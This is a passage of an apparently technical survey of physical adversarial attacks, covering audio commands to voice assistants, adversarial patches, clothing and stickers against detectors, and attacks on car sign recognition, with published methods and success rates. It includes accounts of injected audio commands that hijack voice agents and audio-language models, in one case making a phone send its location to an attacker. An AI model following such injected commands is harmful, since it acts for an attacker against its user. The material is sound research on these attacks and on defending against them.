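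Attacks played through the air can work at longer distances than Yakura and Sakuma's half metre. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites an attack that succeeded at up to 6 metres, even without a line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone.

### Music that blocks a wake word

A smart speaker responds to a request only after a small network on the device detects its wake word, such as "Alexa". In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked this network because it is smaller than the recognisers in the cloud and manufacturers update it less often. Stopping the device from responding was also easier than making a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

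Li and colleagues had no access to Amazon's network, so they built a surrogate from its published design. They composed guitar-like music with a synthesiser that imitates a plucked string. The synthesiser starts each note as a short burst of random values, then repeats the burst while averaging neighbouring values and letting the sound fade. The length of the burst sets the pitch. Because the sound varies smoothly with each note's pitch and volume, they could adjust both by projected gradient descent to raise the surrogate's average loss over simulated rooms, with a penalty for sound above the masking threshold.

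On a real Amazon Echo, the music cut the share of wake words detected from 92% to 10%. The F1 score, which combines this share with the share of detections that are correct, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. Two testers said "Alexa" at about 70 decibels from 1.3 to 3.1 metres away, with the music coming from different directions. The table shows how often the Echo responded, out of 90 attempts:

| Volume of the music | Music 1.4 m from the Echo | Music 2.3 m from the Echo |
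|---|---|---|
| 70 dB | 0 | 14 |
| 60 dB | 0 | 17 |
| 50 dB | 15 | 25 |
| 40 dB | 33 | 39 |

Ordinary noise cannot explain these failures. At 70 decibels and 2.3 metres, the Echo responded 86 to 89 times out of 90 when Li and colleagues played real guitar music, random synthesised music or random single notes. The attack music blocked the wake word every time if it started a second before the word, but never if it started a second after. It lost its effect when Li and colleagues left the simulated rooms out of the optimisation.

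The music can be as loud as the speech, so the perturbation is audible. The combined sound is still an adversarial example under the definition based on a person's label, because a listener would hear someone say "Alexa" over a guitar.

### Hidden and ultrasonic commands

Hidden voice commands, which people hear only as noise, work because speech recognisers discard some of the detail that people rely on to understand speech. An attacker can therefore remove that detail from a spoken command, leaving a sound that the recogniser can still transcribe.

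*Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) describes two early demonstrations, one with loudspeakers about 30 centimetres from a device running Google Now, and one at 50 centimetres in an isolated room without background noise. Anyone nearby could hear the attack sounds but would not understand them. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes an attacker who prepares a collection of such sounds in advance and plays one through a directional loudspeaker or a hacked household device.

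Carlini and Wagner distinguish hidden commands from adversarial examples because the attacker has to synthesise new audio and cannot start from an existing recording. They compare hidden commands to fooling images. The definition based on a person's label also separates the two, since a listener who understood the original command would call the altered version noise.

Ultrasonic commands exploit an imperfection in microphones. *DolphinAttack* (2017) used sound above 20,000 Hz, which people cannot hear. A real microphone's output contains a small amount of the signal's square, which adds frequencies that were not in the original sound. If tones at 30,000 and 31,000 Hz reach the microphone, the squared part contains a new tone at their difference, 1,000 Hz. In the same way, if an attacker uses a spoken command to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, the command reappears at its normal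 pitch inside the microphone.

The recogniser then receives something close to ordinary speech and transcribes it correctly, so there is no classification error. *DolphinAttack* worked on Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants, with demonstrations including starting a video call on an iPhone and changing the navigation system in an Audi. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports high success rates against an Android phone from more than 3 metres away and an Amazon Echo from more than 2 metres.

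Attackers cannot simply raise the power to extend the range, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones. According to *Light Commands* (2020), a strong enough transmission makes the hidden command audible. Attackers have partly avoided this by using several loudspeakers, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites a range of 7.6 metres for one such array. The main defences are physical. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) lists microphones that suppress ultrasound and a detector that relies on ultrasound fading faster with distance than audible sound.

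### Commercial assistants and results from 2026

*CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in songs that worked through the air on Kaldi and that attackers could spread by YouTube and radio. The perturbations were strong, less than 2 decibels below the songs in the over-the-air tests, according to Yakura and Sakuma. The songs also transferred to iFlytek, but other products resisted such attacks. In 2019 Li and colleagues tried several earlier attacks on Alexa and Siri, including those of Carlini and Wagner and of Qin and colleagues, and both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. *Devil's Whisper* (2020), by Yuxuan Chen and colleagues, proposed a general method for physical attacks on commercial devices that treated their recognisers as black boxes.

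An attack that only has to cause errors can work well when played through the air. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes features of speech and converts the changed features back into sound. When this sound was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, the word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech under the same conditions. The phones faced the loudspeaker indoors, and the volume stayed fixed.

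Newer voice agents can operate apps, so a successful attack can do more harm. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second voice's instructions while a user was speaking. Their ten methods included ultrasound, noise-like distortion, fast speech and foreign languages. In physical tests half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front to 28% with it at a right angle. Foreign-language commands succeeded in 10 of 12 single trials at 2 to 5 metres. On a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and in one demonstration the phone sent its live location to the attacker.

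Few of these attacks are adversarial examples. A command in a foreign language, for instance, is ordinary speech, and the model recognises the words correctly but wrongly acts on a voice that isn't the user's. Liu and colleagues therefore built a defence that separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It blocked many of the attacks, but it also raised false alarms in 35% of tests with background noise from an office meeting.

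Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, use convolution to hide an attack rather than to make it robust. They add an optimised echo pattern to a recording so that the perturbation sounds like natural reverberation. Average success rates for different kinds of unwanted behaviour ranged from 79% to 96% on 13 audio-language models, and some recordings transferred to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Chen and colleagues supplied the recordings as digital audio and left tests on real devices to future work, so it is unclear whether the attack would still work once a real room added its own echoes.

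## Printed objects, patches and light

In a physical attack on a camera, the attacker changes something in the scene, such as a road sign, a pair of glasses or the light on a face, rather than the image file. Before the resulting pattern reaches the model, printing alters its colours, distance shrinks it, an oblique angle distorts it, lighting brightens or tints it, and the camera adds noise and blur.

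### Photographed prints

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether ordinary noise attacks survive this process. They altered images to fool Inception v3, printed them beside the originals on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front of them. Software used markers in the corners of each page to cut out and straighten the pictures. Each test used 102 random images, and the attacks made no allowance for printing. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at a limit of 16/255, in per cent:

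| Attack | Originals, photographed | Altered images, as files | Altered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| Basic iterative method | 72.9 | 28.4 | 49.0 |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 71.1 | 1.0 | 60.0 |

The least-likely-class version of the basic iterative method worked best on image files but worst once the images were printed and photographed. Of the images that had fooled the classifier as files, printing and photographing restored the correct label for 12.5% with FGSM, 40.4% with the basic iterative method and 72.2% with the least-likely-class version. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative methods make subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. Smaller changes also survived less well, and 61.1% of the FGSM examples stopped working when changes were limited to 2/255.

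Printing only the images that fooled the classifier with high confidence made FGSM more effective, but it raised the share of basic iterative method images that stopped working when photographed from 40.4% to 60.0%. Their high confidence apparently depended on fine adjustments between pixels that a photograph does not preserve. In simulations, changing the brightness or contrast rarely undid either attack, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression restored the correct label for up to 80% to 90% of images altered by iterative methods.

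*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment and identifies printing as the main obstacle. Its attack computes the loss from the classifier's predictions on the printed and photographed image. Back-propagation can't run through a printer, so the attack calculates the gradient as if printing had changed nothing. This reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, even with faint noise. The altered images worked poorly as digital files because the attack had adapted them to the printer and camera.

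### Expectation over transformation

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat pages from the front. An object in a room can be seen from any side, and standard adversarial examples often stop working when the viewpoint changes. To address this, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) included the viewing conditions in the optimisation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), is also the basis for attacks that simulate many rooms to fool speech recognisers.

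The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations. Each transformation t turns the object into one image that a camera might record. The attacker then looks for the altered object x′ that solves

maximise over x′: E over t in T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class y*, and x is the original object. The distance d measures how different the two objects look under the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Athalye and colleagues measured d in the LAB colour space, where colours an equal distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

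For a solid object, x′ is the colour pattern on its surface, and one step of the optimisation goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of transformations. Each one fixes the object's position and rotation, the camera distance, the lighting, the background and the camera noise.
2. Render the object with its current pattern under each transformation.
3. Run the classifier on every rendered image and compute the loss, which is the negative of the expression in brackets above.
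4. Carry each gradient back through the classifier and the rendering to the surface pattern, and average the gradients.
5. Move the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clip any colour outside the valid range.

Averaging favours changes that help from most viewpoints. If brightening one spot raises the target's log-probability by 3 per unit in one view and lowers it by 1 in another, the average is +1, so the attacker brightens the spot. If the effects are +2 and −2, they cancel and the attacker leaves the spot as it is. The gradient can pass through the rendering because, for a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the surface's colour values plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next to save time.

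They then made a turtle and a baseball with a colour 3D printer. The simulated conditions included every rotation, brightness from half to double the normal level, and printing errors of up to 30% in each colour. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. Inception v3 classified the photographs as follows:

| Object and target class | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
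|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier always recognised copies without the adversarial patterns. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. Two objects are a small sample, but Athalye and colleagues also simulated 200 combinations of object and target. The classifier gave the target class for 83.4% of views on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points between combinations, so some patterns were much less reliable than others. A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally has to be stronger, which makes it easier to see.

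### Masks, printable colours and smooth patterns

An attacker can alter a road sign but not the sky behind it, and no printer can reproduce every colour a screen can show. Attacks that use printed material therefore add a mask and two penalties to the optimisation.

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros, with ones where the attacker may change the object. Multiplying the perturbation by M removes it everywhere else. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, found that the mask's position affects how well the attack works. They first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the changes where they have the most effect. They then put the mask over those places, shaped it to look like graffiti, and optimised again.

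The penalty for unprintable colours comes from a 2016 attack on face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed a palette of colours, photographed it, and reduced the results to 30 colours that the printer could reproduce. The non-printability score of a colour c is the product of its distances from all of them:

NPS(c) = |c − p₁| × |c − p₂| × … × |c − p₃₀|

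The score is zero for a printable colour and small for one close to it. With only two printable shades of grey, 0.1 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while a pixel of 0.85 scores 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.04. The penalty is the sum of all the pixels' scores.

The smoothness penalty is the total variation of the perturbation r:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. Cameras do not reliably capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so fine speckles would be lost. Patches of gradually changing colour also look more natural.

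When Sharif and colleagues could alter every pixel of a face in an image file, an average change of 1.7 brightness steps was enough to fool the network. But printing and scanning such a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps.

Eykholt and colleagues combined the mask and the printability score with an average over many views:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E over xᵢ of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

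J is the loss for the target class y*, and Tᵢ fits the stickers to the position and angle of the sign in image xᵢ. Athalye and colleagues had simulated all their views, but Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, because a simulation may leave out physical effects.

### Road signs and glasses

Eykholt and colleagues used this method to make black and white stickers for a real stop sign, with "speed limit 45" as the target. The classifier, a small network they had trained on 17 kinds of US road sign, gave the target answer at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, from 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60° to the side. They also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 32 kilometres an hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second network, stickers aimed at "speed limit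 80" succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering were less reliable, succeeding in 10 of the 15 stationary tests. Four of the five failures were at the shortest distance.

These tests gave the attacker some help, because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both networks and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With partly random crops that still showed most of the sign, targeted success averaged 70% on the first network and 60% on the second. Including misreadings the attacker did not intend, the networks got the sign wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, which could be enough to cause an accident. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes a simpler variant that puts plain black or white stickers in the same place on every kind of sign, so the attacker does not need a separate design for each.

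Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on paper and stuck them to the front of ordinary glasses frames, which covered about 6.5% of the aligned face image. They distinguished dodging, an untargeted attack in which the network mistakes the wearer for any other person, from impersonation, a targeted attack in which it mistakes the wearer for one chosen person. To make the pattern work for more than one photograph, they optimised it over 30 to 50 pictures of the wearer and shifted and rotated the frames slightly at every step.

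Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each attempt succeeded:

| Wearer | Dodging, 10 people | Dodging, 143 people | Impersonation, 10 people | Impersonation, 143 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| B | 97 | 100 | 88 | 16 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 16 | 100 |

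Impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces. The researchers drew the targets at random, and the same wearer could pass as one target in every photograph but as another in only one out of six. When they also required the network to be confident in its answer, the success rate fell to zero in the two weak cases and from 88% to 48% for wearer A. Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network at all with the standard frames. He was the only person in its training pictures who wore glasses, so any glasses probably made the network more likely to recognise him. The 80% in the table comes from larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

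The conditions also favoured the attack, since the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later produced more robust and less conspicuous frames. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), they used a generative network trained on real glasses designs, and later attacks used objects that cover more of the face, such as masks and medical bandages.

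### Patches that work in many scenes

The stickers and glasses were each made for one object or one person. An adversarial patch is a visible, confined pattern that an attacker can place in many different scenes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to find one, but averaged over whole scenes as well as viewing conditions:

maximise over p: E over x, t and l of [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

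The operator A scales and rotates the patch p according to t, then pastes it into image x at location l. Averaging over many images stops the patch from depending on any particular background, and averaging over locations lets the attacker put the patch almost anywhere in the image. The attack does not limit how much the covered pixels may change.

In one demonstration, the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although a person would still see a banana next to a colourful sticker.

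Brown and colleagues think that patches exploit the way people set up classification tasks. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. In support of this, they found that a patch was much more effective than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. A patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

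A single patch optimised on five networks fooled all of them, and patches optimised on four could also fool a fifth. When Brown and colleagues tried a printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not studied, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they had not used a printability penalty.

### Hiding from an object detector

An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each, and labels it. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would label their patch a toaster and still find everything else. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues found that the stop-sign attack, which used stickers made for classifiers, did not fool the leading detectors of the time.

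The reason is that a detector makes many predictions for each picture. YOLOv2, a popular detector of the late 2010s, divides a picture of 416 by 416 pixels into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and makes five predictions for each cell, 845 in all. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for every class. To hide a person, the attacker has to suppress every prediction that would detect them, since the person is still detected if even one remains.

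Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, therefore minimised the highest score in the picture, along with penalties for unprintable colours and uneven patterns. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current patch onto everyone it found, and adjusted the patch to lower the scores. They compared three versions of the objective, and measured how many of the people found without a patch the detector still found with one:

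| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.5% |

Lowering the "person" score tends to make the detector report a different object in the same place. One patch optimized with this score in its objective came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering the objectness score avoids this because it makes the detector less likely to report any object there.

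These figures come from patches pasted into image files. Thys and colleagues also held a printed patch about 40 centimetres wide in front of a camera. They report it generally worked well if the person held it in the right position, but they give no success rate. Their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### Patterns on cloth

The same kind of patch did much worse on clothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed one on a T-shirt, and it hid a walking wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. Cardboard stays flat, so rotation, scaling and changes of perspective describe nearly all changes in its apparent shape, but cloth also folds, which moves parts of the pattern relative to one another.

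To include folds in the optimisation, Xu and colleagues filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked its corners from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending that gives the displacement of any point p = (u, v) on the shirt:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ cᵢ · U(‖pᵢ − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms describe movements of the whole shirt, such as shifting and stretching. The sum adds local bending around the tracked corners pᵢ. The numbers a and c come from matching the corners in two frames. During the attack, each optimisation step applies such deformations to the pattern before the usual changes in angle, size and light. Xu and colleagues also replaced the printability penalty with a formula, based on 960 printed samples, that predicts how each colour will look on the shirt.

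The table shows how often each printed T-shirt hid its wearer in new videos:

| Design of the pattern | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues' method | 18% | 14% |
| New method without folds | 37% | 26% |
| New method with folds | 57% | 47% |

Modelling the folds in the T-shirt raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on both detectors. The shirt worked best within 4 metres of the camera and 20° of straight ahead. Success dropped sharply at 30°, where the body began to hide part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, success against YOLOv2 was only 32%. In simulations, a pattern made for one detector fooled the other in no more than 13% of frames.

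### 3D textures and transformers

A pattern that covers a whole outfit can work from more angles. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) wrapped the pattern around a digital model of a clothed person so that EOT could include views from all sides. They built the pattern from patches of colour like those in ordinary camouflage to make the clothes look natural.

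Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, used the same 3D approach but did not try to make the pattern look natural, and let every pixel of the texture vary. Two people wore the printed shirt and trousers and turned in circles in front of a camera. An undefended Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.06% of the test images, about twice the 47% for Xu and colleagues' T-shirt. Zhang and colleagues also counted less confident detections, which made theirs a stricter test of the attack in that respect.

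The same clothes also fooled nine defended versions of the detector, with success rates above 64.84%. Most of these defences were designed for small patches. One limits the strength of the network's internal activity, which patches tend to raise. In a simulation, it protected well against patches of the usual size, but the protection disappeared when the attacker accounted for the defence and used a patch 1.5 times as wide, which still covers less of the body than a full set of clothes.

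Much of such success could come from covering a person with anything unusual, so a random pattern is an important control. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* tests clothing with squares of aerogel, an insulating material, on the inside. The squares look black to a thermal camera. With optimised positions, they hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv9 in 80.11% of indoor tests and 76.85% of outdoor tests. Randomly placed squares, the control, succeeded in 26.53% and 23.03%, so the optimisation accounts for most but not all of the effect.

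Success rates like these are usually per frame. *VFACamou* (2026), for example, measures a printed outfit's success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the person wearing it. If the detector misses someone in 80% of frames, it still detects them in five frames every second of a 25-frame-per-second video, which may be enough for a system that tracks people over time.

Recent attacks use more realistic simulations and newer detectors. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles and optimises both the design of each tile and its place on the clothes. It renders the wearer by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a body as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour and allows gradients to pass through. The backgrounds include sun, rain, dusk and night. In simulation, the clothes had an average success rate of 86.2%. Wang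 and colleagues also had the clothes made and tested them outdoors and at different distances.

They tested ten detectors, two of which, Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR, use transformers. If all ten count equally in the average, the clothes must have fooled these two in at least 31% of their combined cases, even if they fooled the other eight every time. Transformers are therefore not immune, but both detectors normally use a convolutional network to extract features for the transformer, so the result may not apply to pure vision transformers.

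### Projected light, lasers and shadows

An attacker can also change the light instead of the object, which leaves no trace afterwards. A projector can throw a pattern onto a face or a sign, a laser can add a bright stripe, and a card held in front of a lamp or the sun can cast a shadow. The attacker optimises the projected pattern, the colour and angle of the beam, or the outline of the shadow. These attacks have fewer options than print because projectors and lasers can only add light and shadows can only remove it, and strong daylight can wash out a projection. Infrared light has the advantage of being visible to cameras but not to people. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines infrared light on the attacker's face, and reports finding a workable light pattern in over 70% of attempts on a large collection of faces. That figure measures how often a suitable pattern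 exists, and success in front of a camera also depends on reproducing the pattern accurately. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test with 50 people in which two open-source face recognition systems and one commercial system were vulnerable to visible projections.

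## Physical attacks on systems in use

A car whose camera misses a stop sign in one video frame may still stop. In a typical driving system, a detector finds objects in each frame, and a tracker links the results from frame to frame and fills in short gaps. A planner then chooses the car's next action, and a controller brakes and steers. Some cars also store the locations of signs they have detected, or compare the camera's view with radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to cause an error that lasts through all these stages until it is too late to brake. Making a car react to something that isn't there can be much easier, because one brief detection may be enough.

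### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that attacks on road signs posed little danger to moving cars. They reasoned that a pattern fools a network only from certain distances, because the camera captures different pixels as it gets closer. Since a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances, they expected the network to read most frames correctly and the car to usually make the right decision.

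They altered photographs of stop signs with FGSM, the basic iterative method and the L-BFGS search, and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate full-size signs a few metres away. The table shows how often the detector YOLO found the sign, in per cent:

| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| FGSM | 57 | 29 |
| Basic iterative method | 29 | 27 |
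| L-BFGS search | 34 | 33 |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones, but it missed most of the unaltered signs too, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection. The exception was FGSM noise that Lu and colleagues built on a sign classifier instead of on YOLO, which reduced detection from 30% to 7%. They suggested that this noise was coarser and so easier to see from further away.

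Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. Others soon made one, including Eykholt and colleagues, whose stickers fooled a sign classifier in most frames from a moving car. By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves made physical objects that fooled detectors, although their method needed large perturbations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

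A change of distance mainly defeats noise that was not designed to survive it, so Lu and colleagues were wrong that it would generally defeat physical attacks. Their other premise, that a car acts on many frames and can tolerate errors in some of them, has held up much better.

### Missed frames and missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested that premise with five combinations of attack and detector. They filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then randomly deleted detections at those rates in a driving simulator and let a tracker, planner and controller respond. They ran each combination ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

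The simulated car never crossed the stop line, although the attacks' average success rate against the detectors was as high as 71.2%. That highest figure, for YOLOv2, is misleading because it averages the share of missed signs over all nine distance ranges, including those beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never found the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack increased misses only in the last 10 metres, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it must start braking before then.

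Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size as the camera approaches. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%, presumably meaning percentage points, since the original attacks had caused none. An attack can therefore affect the whole system if it is designed to. The simulation may also have underestimated the effect of attacks, because it deleted detections independently, whereas real errors may come in long runs that are harder for a tracker to bridge. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) had already found that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully designed ones.

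### Tests on commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They took four recent car models of different popular brands and tried to prevent them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

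Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made five combinations of car and sign. The researchers tried three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, against each combination. They built each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and worked in all three runs. The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate at 18.9% but produced one of the successes, while FTE had the highest at 89.8% and failed on every car.

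These results could overstate or understate the risk. A missing symbol on the dashboard does not show that the car would have driven wrongly. But the researchers drove at only 5 mph, which gave each car about six times as long to spot the sign as it would have had at 30 mph. They also made only three runs per combination, and an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. They estimate that the tests represent at least 33.2% of US sign recognition systems sold in 2023, but this figure counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

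One reason for the failures may be memory. The researchers showed a sign to each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates at m separate moments, the overall rates are

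hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five moments and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. These figures are correct only if the moments are independent. If failures cluster, hiding attacks succeed more often than this and appearing attacks less often.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this model to white-box attacks on printed stop signs at distances of up to 30 metres, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph and that a car needs at most a second to memorise a sign. The table gives success rates in per cent:

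| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | At the least favourable distance | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would have time to see and remember it. When the researchers transferred the attacks to six other detectors, remembering signs cut the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB's appearing attack would still succeed 64.2% of the time in the same kind of test.

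However, memory cannot explain all the attacks' failures on real cars, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the surrogates probably also contributed.

### Other sensors and other targets

A second sensor can correct the camera's error, depending on how the car combines the two. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) explains that some systems interpret each sensor's data separately, which makes disagreements easier to spot. Others merge the data earlier, so an error from one sensor can spread into the shared result. Cars also differ in which sensors' data they can compare. The paper lists 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar for Tesla's system, and 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars for Waymo's.

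Combining sensors does not rule out an attack. The survey describes how Hallyburton and colleagues fed a lidar false signals that were consistent with the camera's view. In another test, 3D-printed shapes made lidar-based detectors falsely detect vehicles.

Gupta and Passerone also describe several ways to change how a sign looks without permanently altering it:

- Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h.
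- Guo and colleagues lit signs with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears in it as coloured stripes.
- Tsuruoka and colleagues made reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and disrupt sign recognition at night, when the car's own headlights shine on them.

Attacks can also target lane-centring systems, which steer a car to keep it in its lane. In one attack, patches that looked like dirt on the road shifted the detected lane to the left, and the car steered left to follow it. Storing a sign detected earlier would not help such a system, because it adjusts the steering continually.

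Attackers can also interfere with a car's estimate of distance. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests on stereo vision, in which two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. Software finds each point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. The point's distance is inversely proportional to that shift.

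Repeated patterns make this matching ambiguous. Suppose a stripe on an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels, and the stripes repeat every 20 pixels. Shifts of 10 and 50 pixels then match almost equally well. The software places the obstacle 30 metres away if it picks 10 pixels, and 6 metres away if it picks 50.

Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A system behind the vehicle calculated that part of it was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and developed defences for both the algorithms and the models. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

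This attack targets depth estimation, not classification. The system can correctly recognise a vehicle and still brake because it misjudges the distance. The university's account gives no success rates, so the attack's reliability is unclear. In a test reported in *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. *DepthVanish* concludes that small patches need a more structured design.

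### The patterned car

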